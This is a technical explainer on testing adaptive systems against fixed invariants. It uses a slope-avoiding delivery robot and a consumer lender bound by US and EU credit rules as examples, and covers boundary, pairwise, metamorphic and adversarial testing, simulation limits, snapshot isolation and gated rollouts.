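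The operators still have to choose an angle. They might try 12°, just above the sliding limit for wet leaves, reasoning that the robot would slide. But on a dry day with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the robot can stop on a 12° ramp in about 0.4 metres. Accurate evidence from its own trips could show this, so the requirement isn't an invariant as it stands.

One repair is to include grip in the definition of the region, so that it contains every approach to a slope whose angle θ and friction coefficient μ satisfy tan θ > μ. Driving onto a slope where the robot can't stop is wrong, whatever its delivery record. Testers would set the friction in a simulator or lay down a surface with known grip, rather than use the robot's own estimate. The robot could still learn which ramps are safe when dry.

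This works only if the robot can sense the grip before its wheels are on the slope. If it can't, the operators need a single limit for all weather, such as 8°, where the robot can still stop within 2 metres on wet leaves. They also need to give a different reason for the limit, that the robot can't sense the grip in advance. A hundred successful descents on dry days wouldn't change that, but a better sensor might. Fitting one is an engineering decision, and the owner can reconsider the limit at the same time.

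The rule "Do not enter" doesn't cover a robot that is already on the slope, perhaps because students carried it there as a prank. If the slope is too steep, no output can stop the robot, and a test that requires it to stop will fail after every update, so nobody can learn anything from the failures. The allowed outcomes must include something the robot can do, such as steering away from people and sounding an alarm.

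Two reasonable invariants can also conflict. Suppose the robot must not wait in a road, and it is halfway across one when it detects a steep ramp on the far side. The robot would break a rule by either entering the ramp or waiting. Reversing satisfies both rules, provided that both sets of allowed outputs include it. When two regions overlap, testers should check that their allowed sets share at least one output.

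### An applicant with no income

A lender's first draft of the rule might be "refuse every applicant with no income". A retired engineer with no pension and $400,000 in savings then applies to borrow $5,000. Her application already lists her savings, so the lender needs no new evidence to see that the draft is wrong.

US law handles her case better. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.51 Ability to Pay* states that it would be unreasonable to issue a credit card to somebody "who does not have any income or assets". This is close to an invariant, since the region is applicants with no income or assets and the forbidden outcome is issuing them a card. Income includes seasonal wages, retirement benefits, public assistance, alimony and child support, and assets include savings and investments.

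US federal regulations cover mortgages in a separate section, *§ 1026.43 Minimum standards for transactions secured by a dwelling* (eCFR), which forbids a lender to make a covered loan without a reasonable, good-faith finding that the borrower can repay it. The lender must consider income or assets, but may not count the value of the home that secures the loan. The EU's rule is milder. Under *Creditworthiness Assessment*, a chapter of its directive on mortgages, the lender's assessment must not rely predominantly on the property being worth more than the loan or on its price going up.

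The US mortgage section also has exceptions. Its ability-to-repay requirement doesn't cover reverse mortgages, which let homeowners borrow against a home they already own, or temporary loans of 12 months or less that help people buy a new home before selling the old one. A region that contained every loan to a person without income would forbid loans the law permits, so the region has to specify the type of loan.

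The EU's new rules on consumer credit apply from 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). They cover loans of up to €100,000, including very small loans that the previous rules excluded. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) allows a lender to grant credit only if its assessment indicates the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. The assessment may consider evidence of "income or other sources of repayment" as well as assets.

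The preamble, in the final text from the Council of the EU, gives examples of what a lender can consider besides present income and savings, such as collateral, guarantees, or good evidence that a loan for studies will bring the borrower a future income. A medical student with no income and no assets might therefore qualify, so the rule "refuse everyone with no income and no assets" is still too broad.

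In a better version, the lender refuses applicants or refers them to staff if they have no current or reasonably expected income, no assets, nobody with means who would share liability for the debt, and no reliable access to another person's income. Referral is allowed partly because the directive gives people the right to a human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

The lender doesn't need a matching invariant requiring approval for everyone who can repay, because the directive's preamble allows lenders to refuse credit even after a positive assessment.

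Most of what these laws require isn't suitable for an invariant. Whether a borrower is "likely" to repay, or has a "reasonable ability" to, is a prediction, and predictions ought to change with evidence. The official interpretation of the US mortgage rule permits lenders to change their standards over time "in response to empirical information" (quoted by rlcarey, 2017, in *Excessive DTI*, on a forum for bankers). An adaptive system can therefore keep learning about seasonal workers. Only its response to the extreme case, a borrower with no means to repay, stays fixed.

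Suppose another lender's records show that half of the people who declared no means repaid their loans anyway. This would be real evidence that needs explaining, and the most likely explanation is that these people had cash earnings or family help that the application form didn't ask about. The region should therefore require records that confirm the absence of means. A blank box on the form shouldn't be enough, because many databases store a missing income as zero, which makes an applicant who skipped the question look the same as one with no income.

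After these changes, the records for the two invariants might look like this:

| | Robot | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Any approach to a slope steeper than 8°, from far enough away to brake | Unsecured loans where records confirm no income now or expected, no assets, nobody with means to share liability and no dependable access to another person's income |
| Allowed outcomes | Wait, turn back or take another path | Refuse, or refer to staff |
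| Reason | The robot can't sense grip in advance and may be unable to stop | There is no source of money for the repayments |
| Owner | Head of robot safety | Head of credit policy |
| What would reopen the question | A sensor that measures grip before the robot enters | A source of repayment that the region overlooks, or a change in the law |

### When a fixed rule is wrong

A test that requires an answer to stay the same also preserves any mistake in that answer. In one documented example, an earlier version of the US credit card rule excluded people who could repay.

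Congress passed the Credit CARD Act in 2009. According to Fox Business' *CFPB Changes Stay-at-Home Spouse Rule*, the Act's main purpose was to stop students from running up card debts they couldn't repay. The Federal Reserve's rule implementing the Act took effect on 1 October 2011. It required card companies to consider only the applicant's own income or assets, according to Orrick's *CFPB Amends Credit Card Ability-to-Pay Rule* (2013). Under the old wording, as copied on CustomsMobile, it was unreasonable to issue a card to somebody without "any independent income or assets".

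A 40-year-old who looked after the children while a partner earned the money had no independent income. In 2013 the CFPB reported that card companies had turned down people who could have managed the debt, and that a significant number of them might be stay-at-home spouses or partners. It added that over 16 million married people didn't work outside the home. Those people might benefit from a change, but the agency didn't say how many people the companies had refused.

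Suppose a card company had an adaptive system in 2012 and stored this applicant as a test case, with refusal as the only allowed outcome. If the system had learned from outside data that such people repay and approved the application, the test would have failed, and the testers would have blocked a better decision. They would have been right about the law, with no reason to notice that it was unfair.

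The CFPB received over 300 comments on its proposed amendment and issued the final version on 29 April 2013, almost 19 months after the original rule took effect. The final version, available on GovInfo, removed the requirement for "independent" means for applicants aged 21 or over. Card companies could now count income that these applicants could reasonably expect to access. Under the current rule, for example, a partner's pay counts if the partner regularly uses it to cover the applicant's expenses. It doesn't count if it goes into an account the applicant can't use, none of it pays for the applicant's expenses, and the applicant has no legal share in it.

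The amended rule permits card companies to count shared income but doesn't require them to. After 2013, a company could legally have kept its old test and gone on refusing the people the amendment was meant to help. The owner therefore has to ask both whether a rule is still legal and whether the reason for it still holds. A rule meant to prevent unpayable debts gives no reason to refuse somebody whose partner reliably pays the bills.

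Leaving the decision to learning wouldn't have avoided the problem, since missing feedback can preserve a wrongful refusal that no one wrote down as a rule. The Federal Reserve's rule was at least public, so members of Congress and consumer groups could read it and object, which is much harder to do with a learned weight.

A lender's private list of invariants gets that kind of scrutiny only if the lender arranges it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend involving people with diverse perspectives in designing a test suite and considering how failures affect different groups. A lender could show its draft to debt advisers and to people who live on a partner's income before it finalises the expected answers.

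Allowing the system to refer applicants in the region to staff, as well as refuse them, can also help the lender correct the region. Staff will sometimes find an applicant who can repay from a source nobody thought of, and the owner can use that case to correct the region when the lender next revises its suite. If the system may only refuse, the lender learns nothing more about the people in the region.

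## Turning an invariant into test cases

The robot's invariant applies to every approach to a slope steeper than 8°. Slopes, loads and speeds vary continuously, so the invariant covers infinitely many inputs, while a test suite might hold a few hundred. The robot could pass every test and still drive down a ramp that no test covers. Testers can't try every input, but they can choose cases where a failure is most likely or would do the most harm. They usually start with typical inputs and inputs near the invariant's boundary, then combine conditions and search for the worst input they can find.

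### Typical cases and boundary cases

A typical case is one the system could easily encounter, such as a 12° ramp on a dry day with a half load. It is worth storing, though it may look too easy, because forgetting can damage behaviour anywhere in the region and a failure here would affect the most people.

Testers can find typical cases by dividing the region into *equivalence classes*, groups of inputs that they expect the system to treat alike. For the lender, one class might be people whose business has just failed, and another people whose benefits have run out. In an ordinary program, one case from each class is often enough because the same code handles the whole class. But a learned model may treat two members of a class differently, so it's safer to test several from each.

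CMU's course slides recommend testing a variable's minimum and maximum, the values next to them and one in the middle, because errors often occur at the boundaries. In an adaptive system, boundary cases also give earlier warning, because learning can move a limit gradually. Suppose the robot refuses any slope steeper than 6° at release, and each week of successful deliveries raises that limit by 0.1°. It starts to break the invariant after week 20, when its limit passes 8°. A test on an 8.5° ramp fails in week 25, but a test on a 15° ramp keeps passing until week 90.

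A case at 8.1° would fail in week 21, but only if the testers can measure the ramp that accurately. If their measurements can be off by 0.3°, the ramp might actually be at 7.9°, where the robot is allowed to drive.

A 7.5° ramp lies just outside the region, so the invariant allows the robot to drive or wait. Testers should run this case anyway, because a robot that never moved would pass every test inside the region. They can report the result separately without letting it block an update.

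Boundary cases can also show that a region is badly defined. The lender's region requires an applicant to have no assets, so the nearest case outside it is an applicant with $1 in savings. The invariant doesn't cover her, although $1 won't help her repay $5,000. The head of credit policy might therefore change "no assets" to "assets worth less than one monthly instalment". The original reason still holds, since such an applicant couldn't make even the first payment.

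### Combinations of conditions

The robot may handle a steep slope and wet leaves separately but fail when it meets both. Suppose the testers choose four levels for each of five conditions:

- slope: 8.5°, 12°, 18° or 25°
- surface: dry paving, wet paving, gravel or wet leaves
- load: 0, 10, 20 or 30 kg
- speed: 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 metres per second
- heading, measured from the line straight down the slope: 0°, 15°, 30° or 45°

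There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. At three minutes each on a real ramp, running them all would take about 51 hours after every update.

*Pairwise testing* instead requires every pair of levels from two different conditions to appear together in at least one test. A list of tests that does this is called a *covering array*. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes a construction that needs q² tests for q + 1 conditions with q levels each, provided that q is a prime or a power of a prime. With q = 4, it covers five conditions in 16 tests, which take 48 minutes. Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* also includes an array of this size.

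Here is one such set for the robot. Each cell is one test and gives the load, speed and heading.

| Slope | Dry paving | Wet paving | Gravel | Wet leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5° | 0 kg, 0.5 m/s, 0° | 10 kg, 1.5 m/s, 45° | 20 kg, 2 m/s, 15° | 30 kg, 1 m/s, 30° |
| 12° | 10 kg, 1 m/s, 15° | 0 kg, 2 m/s, 30° | 30 kg, 1.5 m/s, 0° | 20 kg, 0.5 m/s, 45° |
| 18° | 20 kg, 1.5 m/s, 30° | 30 kg, 0.5 m/s, 15° | 0 kg, 1 m/s, 45° | 10 kg, 2 m/s, 0° |
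| 25° | 30 kg, 2 m/s, 45° | 20 kg, 1 m/s, 0° | 10 kg, 0.5 m/s, 30° | 0 kg, 1.5 m/s, 15° |

Five conditions with four levels each form 10 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 160. Each test covers 10 combinations, so 16 tests are just enough to cover all 160, with each combination appearing exactly once.

Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three conditions together. Suppose an update makes the robot brake too late only when it carries 30 kg over wet leaves at 2 metres per second. The 16 tests in the table include each pair of these conditions but never all three together, so the robot passes every test. The table covers only 160 of the 640 three-way combinations of levels. By Grömping's formula for larger arrays, testers need 64 tests to cover every three-way combination and 256 to cover every four-way one.

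How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause real failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, compared records from several kinds of ordinary software. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, pairwise testing could have detected 97% of the flaws. In a NASA program for planning spacecraft operations, it found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of those in the engine and interfaces. No failure they reviewed needed more than six conditions. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore advises testers in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* to cover four-way to six-way combinations, but warns that even this can't guarantee finding every defect.

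These figures come from hand-written programs, where a bug is often a mistake in one rule about two or three conditions. A learned model can add up small effects from all its inputs, so it may fail only when all five conditions are near their worst. Testers should therefore add some extreme combinations by hand, such as a 25° slope with wet leaves, 30 kg, 2 metres per second and a 45° heading.

Some encouraging evidence comes from automated driving. NIST quotes a 2023 comparison of test methods by Klück and colleagues, in which tests covering all three-way combinations found every type of fault. Random testing and search-based testing did not find every type in every experiment. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) claims only that such methods "can add confidence" in autonomous systems, for which many conventional methods are a poor fit.

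Pairwise testing is also weak when the order of events matters, as Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004. The robot might stop correctly at a ramp, wait a minute, plan its route again and then drive down. A list of slopes and loads doesn't include that sequence, so the testers have to write it as a separate case. The levels leave gaps too, since no case in the table tests a 10° slope.

Some combinations of values can't occur. A lender's list of test applications might pair "aged 19" with "retired after 30 years". If the testers delete that application, they also lose the other pairs of values it covered, so they need to put those pairs into new tests.

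### Relations between outputs

The cases so far have fixed answers, so they only cover inputs inside the invariant region. Outside that region, the lender may not know whether approval is right, but it can still know how two decisions should compare. For example, removing an applicant's income, with everything else equal, must never turn a refusal into an approval.

Testers call this a *metamorphic relation*. CMU's slides write the general form as f(g(x)) = h(f(x)), meaning that if a tester changes the input in a known way g, the output must change in a known way h. The income relation is looser because it fixes only a direction. If sₜ(x) is the applicant's score after update t, and x⁻ is the same application without the income, then a slightly stricter version of the relation is

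sₜ(x⁻) ≤ sₜ(x)

The relation can stay fixed while the right answers change. When the lender refused the ski instructor's application in January, it also had to refuse the same application with her wages removed. In autumn it approved her, so either decision on the version without wages would satisfy the relation. Nobody has to decide which answer was correct, so the lender can apply the relation to every application it received last month.

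But the relation can't replace the stored applicant with no means. In the lending system whose weight w slowly shrank towards zero, losing an income always lowered the score by the size of w. The relation therefore held at every update, even update 1,791, when the system began approving people with no income.

"Everything else equal" also needs care. Suppose the software calculates the ratio of an applicant's debts to her income. If she has no income, the calculation divides by zero, and a programmer may have replaced the resulting error with 0, the same ratio as for someone with no debts. A refused applicant could then be approved because she lost her job. Testers will catch this only if they send the changed application through the whole system, because editing the model's inputs directly skips the faulty calculation.

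Similarly, making a slope steeper must never change the robot's decision from stop to go. Testers could check this relation on gentle slopes as well as steep ones.

### CheckList and its successors

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines fixed answers and relations in CheckList, a method for testing language software. CheckList has three types of test. A *minimum functionality test* uses simple inputs with known answers, like the stored applicants with no means. An *invariance test* changes something that should not affect the output, such as an applicant's name. A *directional expectation test* makes a change, such as removing an income, that should move the output in a known direction.

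They tried the method on commercial software that classifies text as positive or negative. When they added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines, Google's product gave a noticeably more positive score in 34.6% of cases. Replacing one place name with another changed its output in 20.8% of cases. Products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon each failed at least 90% of a set of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

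Those products are years out of date, but the results on how people write tests are still useful. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 participants two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Participants without CheckList wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Participants with its list of language skills and its templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs. They also produced about 198 examples per test, compared with 7.

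A template is a pattern with gaps that software fills in. The lender could write one for an applicant with no means to repay and vary the age, region, loan purpose and years at the same address. This would produce thousands of applications with the same allowed outcomes. But the applications resemble one another, so a thousand passes from one template are weaker evidence than a thousand passes on more varied applications.

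Practitioners now apply the same idea to systems that write text, where many answers can be right. CMU's slides suggest using a language model to produce test data and checking properties of the system's output instead of comparing it with one correct answer. In their example, a quiz generator must give four answers of fewer than 15 words each, which a short program can check. The answers' relevance is harder to define, so the slides suggest asking another language model to judge it, after confirming that its judgements agree with people's.

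Testers should use a program to check an invariant wherever possible. For example, a program can check the payment records to see whether a customer-service agent issued a refund. If they need a model as judge, they should use a locked one, because otherwise a change in the judge could look like a change in the system.

### Searching for the worst input

People write test cases for dangers they can imagine. *Adversarial search* uses a program to look for inputs that make the system fail, including ones nobody thought of.

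In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at Google's DeepMind developed a way to search for failures in agents that learn from rewards. They tested a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated human figure, which failed if it fell over. A typical trained figure fell once in 110,000 attempts, so random testing would usually find no failures in a reasonable time.

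They got around this by using records from early in training, when the agent failed often. From these records, which showed where each attempt started and how it ended, they trained a second network to predict the chance of failure from a given start. They then drew a batch of random starts, ran the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

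| | Simulated car | Simulated human figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median attempts to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Median attempts to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction in attempts | 198 times | 3,100 times |

For the figure, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

An adaptive robot's earlier versions could supply the same kind of records. But the method assumes the new version's failures are related to the earlier ones. If the robot used to stop reliably on wet leaves and an update taught it to ignore them, a predictor trained on its older failures may have no basis for choosing wet leaves as a test case.

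Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating every start that had led to a failure in training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one of the five human figures, which had learned to handle those starts but still fell from others. A suite made only of old failures has the same weakness, so testers should repeat the search after updates as well as run the stored cases. When a search finds a violation, they can save the exact input and consider it for the suite.

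But they shouldn't directly compare failure rates from different searches. Each search picks inputs that are hard for one version, so the robot may face a different set of ramps every time. Only the stored cases allow a direct comparison between updates, because every version is tested on the same ramps.

A search for violations is much easier if the program can measure how close each run came to one. The robot's margin could be the distance between its front wheels and the top of the ramp when it stops. If it stops 60 centimetres short at one speed and 20 centimetres short at a slightly higher one, the program can keep raising the speed to look for a violation. If the program records only that the robot passed both times, it has no basis for choosing which speed to try next.

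A search for violations may find none because the search is weak. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, report that many image models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. They also describe agents that navigated mazes as well as people on average but failed completely in some surprisingly simple ones. Even a strong search can't prove that no violation exists. *Formal verification* can sometimes prove that a model obeys a rule for every input in a region, but Kohli and colleagues say it doesn't scale easily to large models.

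### The limits of simulation

Most searches take place in a simulator because sending a real robot towards a steep ramp thousands of times is impractical. The simulator also provides the exact angle of every slope, so a program can judge each run automatically.

According to CMU's slides, the quality of such a test depends on the quality of the simulator. A small error in friction can reverse the result. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and decides to stop 1.4 metres before the top of the ramp. It covers 0.75 metres before the brakes act. If the simulator gives wet leaves a friction coefficient of 0.2, the robot needs another 0.57 metres and stops 8 centimetres short of the top. If the coefficient for real leaves is 0.15, it needs 0.76 metres and passes the top by 11 centimetres.

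The testers can reduce this risk by repeating a few of the simulated cases on a real ramp, with a rope on the robot, and comparing the stopping distances. If the real robot consistently travels farther before stopping, they should lower the simulated friction or require a larger margin. They should also record the simulator version, since a new release can change the results even if the robot hasn't learned anything.

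Faults in the simulated images are harder to correct. A simulator might draw wet leaves as a flat brown texture, so a simulated test could miss a change in how the robot responds to real leaves. Recordings from the robot's own trips can help, but they contain few steep ramps if the robot has been avoiding them.

The lender doesn't need a physical simulator because it can invent applications that its software can't distinguish from real ones. But the invented details have to be plausible. If every test applicant with no income also has a blank employment history, the lender may be testing how the software responds to blank fields rather than to a lack of income.

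### Finding corner cases in existing data

Testers can also look for unusual failures in data they already have. Heller and Gurung define a corner case by how unexpectedly poor the performance is, rather than by how extreme the case is, so their method must first establish the expected performance.

They applied it to a model that identifies pedestrians in computer-generated street scenes. After removing faulty records and people too far away to matter, they had 58,809 pedestrians, each with a score for how closely the model's outline matched the true one. They then repeated four steps:

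1. They looked through the pedestrians that the model had handled badly.
2. They suggested a reason, such as poor light, and found a way to measure it.
3. They checked that the measurement was related to performance and added something to the reasons they already had.
4. They kept only the pedestrians that scored unusually badly even after taking every reason so far into account.

"Unusually badly" means in the lowest 10% among pedestrians with a similar measurement, such as similar brightness. *Quantile regression*, a statistical method, estimates the upper limit of that 10%. This was done for eight measurements, including distance, brightness, contrast and how much another person or a car hid the pedestrian. Only about 0.15% of pedestrians fell below all eight limits. They were reasonably close and well lit, but the model still missed most of their outline.

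A ninth round failed. The remaining pedestrians mostly wore muted colours, which suggested that bright clothes helped the model, but the dataset had too few people in bright clothes to support another rule. Heller and Gurung acknowledge that their method needs a lot of data and finds only problems that the dataset already contains.

The robot's operators could use the same steps on recorded stops. They would predict the usual margin from the slope, speed and surface, then look at stops that came much closer to the edge than expected. If several of those stops were on ramps with painted stripes, the testers could add stripes to their list of conditions.

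The method discards failures that anyone would expect, such as a badly detected pedestrian in the dark, so testers shouldn't use it to decide which cases to leave out. An invariant must hold in those cases too, since a robot that predictably fails to stop at night is as dangerous as one that fails for a surprising reason.

### Recording a test case

A stored input and an expected output aren't enough for an adaptive system. Testers also need to record what learned state to load, what counts as a violation and how to measure the margin. Without the reason for choosing the case, a later tester might delete it as a duplicate. A complete record for each system might look like this:

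| | Robot | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Do not enter a slope steeper than 8° | Do not approve an unsecured loan for someone with no means to repay |
| Input | 8.5° ramp, wet leaves, 30 kg load, 2 m/s, heading 0°; start 5 m before the ramp on level ground, with a delivery waiting at the bottom | $5,000 over two years; records confirm no income now or expected, no assets, nobody to share liability and no access to another person's income; ten years at the same address and no missed payments |
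| Learned state | Full snapshot, including remembered routes | Full snapshot, including any stored rules |
| Test setting | Named simulator version, friction coefficient 0.2; occasional repeats on a real ramp | Complete application system, disconnected from payments |
| Allowed outcomes | Wait, turn back or take another path | Refuse, or refer to staff |
| Violation | Any wheel crosses the top edge of the ramp | Approval of any amount |
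| Margin | Shortest distance from the front wheels to the edge, in metres | Approval threshold minus the applicant's score |
| Related check | A steeper ramp must not turn a stop into a go | Adding an income of $2,500 a month must not lower the score |
| Reason for this case | Close to the boundary, with three conditions that the pairwise set never combines | Everything except the means to repay favours approval |
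| Use in learning | None | None |
| Owner | Head of robot safety | Head of credit policy |

The delivery at the bottom of the ramp favours going down, and the spotless payment history favours approving the loan. Without them, both systems might pass just because nothing in the test favoured the forbidden outcome. The robot starts 5 metres away because, at 2 metres per second on these leaves, it needs about 2 metres to react and brake.

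## Running the tests while the system learns

A stored test case gives a reliable result only if the system stays the same while the test runs. An adaptive lending system may update several times before a long suite finishes, so testers run the suite on a frozen copy and use the result to decide whether to deploy the latest update.

### One test cycle

Suppose the lending system learns from each day's repayments and the lender wants to use the new version the next morning. Overnight, the testers work through six steps:

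1. Take a snapshot of everything the system has learned.
2. Load it into an isolated environment that can't reach customers, payments or the live system.
3. Switch learning off in the copy.
4. Run every case in the suite, restoring the snapshot's memory before each one.
5. Record the outputs and scores, along with the version that produced them.
6. Release the update, hold it back, or roll the live system back to an earlier version.

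A snapshot has to come from a single moment. If copying takes ten minutes and the system keeps learning, the file may mix old and new weights into a version that never ran and can behave unlike either source. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) blended the weights of weak and strong versions of a simulated robot's controller, and blends near the middle failed almost every time. Those versions came from separate training runs, and weights minutes apart in the same run should differ far less, but pausing learning during the copy avoids the risk.

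Without isolation, a system that wrongly approves the $5,000 test loan might pay the money out. The isolated environment also has to process data the same way as the live one. AT*SQA's *How to Test AI-Based Systems Micro-Credential Syllabus*, a study guide for software testers, notes that companies often use different data pipelines for testing and live use. If the live pipeline turns a missing income into zero and the test pipeline rejects the form, the suite can't show how the live system treats that applicant.

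Restoring the memory between tests matters because what the agent saves during one test can help it pass the next. A customer-service agent might refuse an unjustified refund in the first test and save a note about it. In the second test it reads the note and refuses again, whereas a real customer would meet an agent with no such note. Testers should restore the memory to the snapshot rather than empty it, since older notes may lead the agent to grant unjustified refunds.

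In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report for the US Department of Defense, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) treat a system's inputs and resulting behaviour as the minimum testers need to diagnose a decision. They want the system to record these automatically because people can't record every test condition by hand. A lender should also record the scores, since the output "refuse" is the same whether the score was −5 or −0.0009.

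Finally, the version put into use must be the one that passed the tests. If the live system updates after each of a hundred repayments a day, it will update about eight times during a two-hour test run. The lender should release the snapshot it tested and save the latest repayments for the next cycle.

### How a system learns from its own tests

The ISTQB syllabus warns that testing can alter an adaptive system. According to AT*SQA, one reason is that testers deliberately supply bad inputs, usually in proportions that would never occur in real use.

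Suppose the lender receives 2,000 applications a day, 20 of them from people with no means to repay. The software adjusts its approval threshold to approve 60% of applications, which is 1,200 a day. One night, the testers send 400 invented applicants with no means through the live system, raising the share of such applicants that day from 1% to 17.5%. The system correctly refuses all 400, so that night's report shows a perfect score. But to approve 60% of the day's 2,400 applications, it must approve 1,440, all from real applicants. It lowers its threshold until it approves 72% of real applications, so the tests have loosened the lender's standards.

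A system that receives the expected answers as feedback can also learn the test cases themselves. The robot might learn to stop at one simulated 8.5° ramp and still drive down a similar ramp behind the library. It would keep passing the suite, but a pass would no longer be good evidence of how it behaves at other ramps.

Switching learning off in the copy prevents both problems only if the test records stay out of the training data. If the copy writes its decisions to the database used for the next night's training, the live system will still learn from them. The testers need to label their records and check that the training program leaves them out.

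They can also check that the switch works. The learned state should be identical before and after the run, and running the cases in reverse order shouldn't change the results beyond the system's usual randomness. A larger change means something is carrying over from one case to the next.

Systems that learn from rewards often try a random action now and then, in case it turns out better than the usual one. If the switch also turns off these experiments, the copy will be more cautious than the live robot. Testers should leave the experiments on whenever the live system runs them.

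### What should start a test run

Testers rerun ordinary software's test suite when a programmer changes the code. A system that keeps learning also changes without code edits, so its tests need other triggers, and each of these misses some changes.

| Trigger | Advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | Finds damage before or soon after the version goes into use | Changes that nobody counted as updates |
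| Fixed schedule | Works even if nobody announced a change | Violations that start and end between two runs |
| Drift alarm | Directs testing to times when the inputs have changed | Damage that occurs while the inputs stay the same |
| New supplier, prompt or document store | Covers changes made outside the learning process | Changes that the supplier doesn't disclose |

A drift alarm is the weakest of these on its own. It compares recent inputs with earlier ones, so it could have missed the slow shrinking of the lending system's weight w, which could happen without any change in the applicants. A rush of holiday borrowers could also set it off in a week when the system learned nothing.

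Testing after every update is the natural way to check an invariant, and scheduled tests are a useful backup. AT*SQA recommends periodic regression tests with trusted data to detect poisoning.

### When a supplier changes the system

An assistant that a company builds on another firm's language model can start behaving differently overnight, even if it doesn't learn from its users and the company hasn't changed its own code. The supplier may release a new model version, or an employee may add documents to the store that the assistant searches for answers.

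Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a "frozen regression suite" for this situation. The setting is regulated software such as healthcare systems, and the case study is an assistant that answers questions about how to use a clinical research platform. The suite is a compact set of cases that cover the main uses of the assistant and its past failures. It draws on four kinds of test:

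- questions with required facts, such as the correct number of days for a visit window
- requests the assistant must refuse or redirect, such as a request for a diagnosis
- attempts to extract invented names and record numbers that testers planted in the data
- pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as a patient's age or gender

The suite runs automatically after a change of supplier, model version, prompt templates or search ranking, or after a major update to the documents. Testers then compare the new outputs with earlier ones and look for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal. The wording may differ. The company accepts the change or rolls it back, and keeps the results as evidence for auditors.

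This is close to an invariant suite, except that the changes come from the model's supplier instead of a learning process. However, Zhou also suggests tiers of change, which are too loose for invariants. A new supplier might require the full suite, and a minor prompt edit only a subset. The ISTQB's advice to test after "significant" changes has the same weakness, since deleting one sentence from a prompt might remove the instruction never to give a diagnosis. Testing after "major" updates to the documents is also too loose, since a single new page can change an answer.

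The framework also leaves each company to choose its own thresholds, and Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated it across several organisations. The design is sensible, but there is no evidence yet that it reduces failures.

### What late detection costs

If 1% of the lender's 2,000 daily applicants have no means to repay, a system that starts approving all of these applicants makes 20 wrong loans a day. A 1% share is much larger than the one in ten thousand assumed earlier, but it could be realistic for a company that offers emergency loans.

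Suppose the lender tests once a night and the violation starts at a random time. On average it will last half a day before the next test, so the lender makes about 10 wrong loans. The expected number is

N × p × T ÷ 2

where N is the number of applications a day, p is the share from people with no means, and T is the number of days between tests. The worst case is twice as large, because the violation could start just after a test.

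| Time between tests | Average wrong loans before detection | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 day | 10 | 20 |
| 7 days | 70 | 140 |
| 30 days | 300 | 600 |

These figures assume that applications arrive evenly, that the suite catches the violation on the first try, and that somebody stops the system immediately. If running the suite and reaching the person in charge together take five hours, the lender makes about four more wrong loans.

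Violations often don't start at random times either. If the system updates at 1 a.m. and the testers run the suite at midnight, a bad update stays in use for 23 hours and produces about 19 wrong loans. Moving the test to 1:30 a.m. reduces the number of wrong loans to less than one without requiring more test runs.

A *gate*, a check that an update must pass before it goes into use, works better still. The lender tests the new version while the old one is still making the decisions. If the suite covers the violation, that update leads to no wrong loans, however rarely the lender updates.

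The gate can't catch violations that the suite doesn't cover. The lender might discover one only when borrowers miss their payments. If that takes five months, 20 wrong loans a day add up to about 3,000. A gate also can't stop a change that bypasses it, such as the supplier replacing the model without notice, so a lender with a gate should still test the live system on a schedule.

### Holding an update and rolling back

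When an update fails a test case before release, the lender can hold it and keep using the old version. This is safe only if the old version passes the same case. If both fail, perhaps because the testers have just added the case, the lender has to find an older version that passes or send the affected applications to staff.

AT*SQA describes a more relaxed rule for comparing versions, under which the new version passes if its results are similar to or better than the old version's. This rule works for checking the accuracy of a recommendation system but, like back-to-back testing, it misses faults that both versions share.

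An agent built on a language model may refuse a refund in four runs of a test and grant it in the fifth, perhaps because of a fault in the test environment. It is then unclear whether the agent passed. *AgentAssay* (2026) presents a tool that tests such agents and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. An operator could release the update after a pass, reject it after a fail, and hold it for more runs if the result is inconclusive. The tool stops repeating a test once the evidence is strong enough for a verdict, which its developers say cuts the number of runs by 78%.

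If the faulty version is already in use, the lender can roll back to the last snapshot that passed. This removes the fault along with everything useful that the system has learned since, and it doesn't cancel the loans. The fault will probably return if the system trains again on the same records, so somebody has to find the records responsible or leave out the whole batch.

### Learning after every interaction

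A gate is easy to operate when the system updates once a night. Some systems update after every repayment, delivery or conversation, and whether testers can keep up depends on how much time and compute each test takes.

If scoring one application takes a hundredth of a second, the lender can run all 400 test cases in four seconds, so it can repeat them after every repayment. The robot's simulator might need 30 seconds per case, so running a suite of 300 cases one after another takes two and a half hours. If the robot finishes a trip and updates every 20 minutes, it needs eight simulators running in parallel to test every version.

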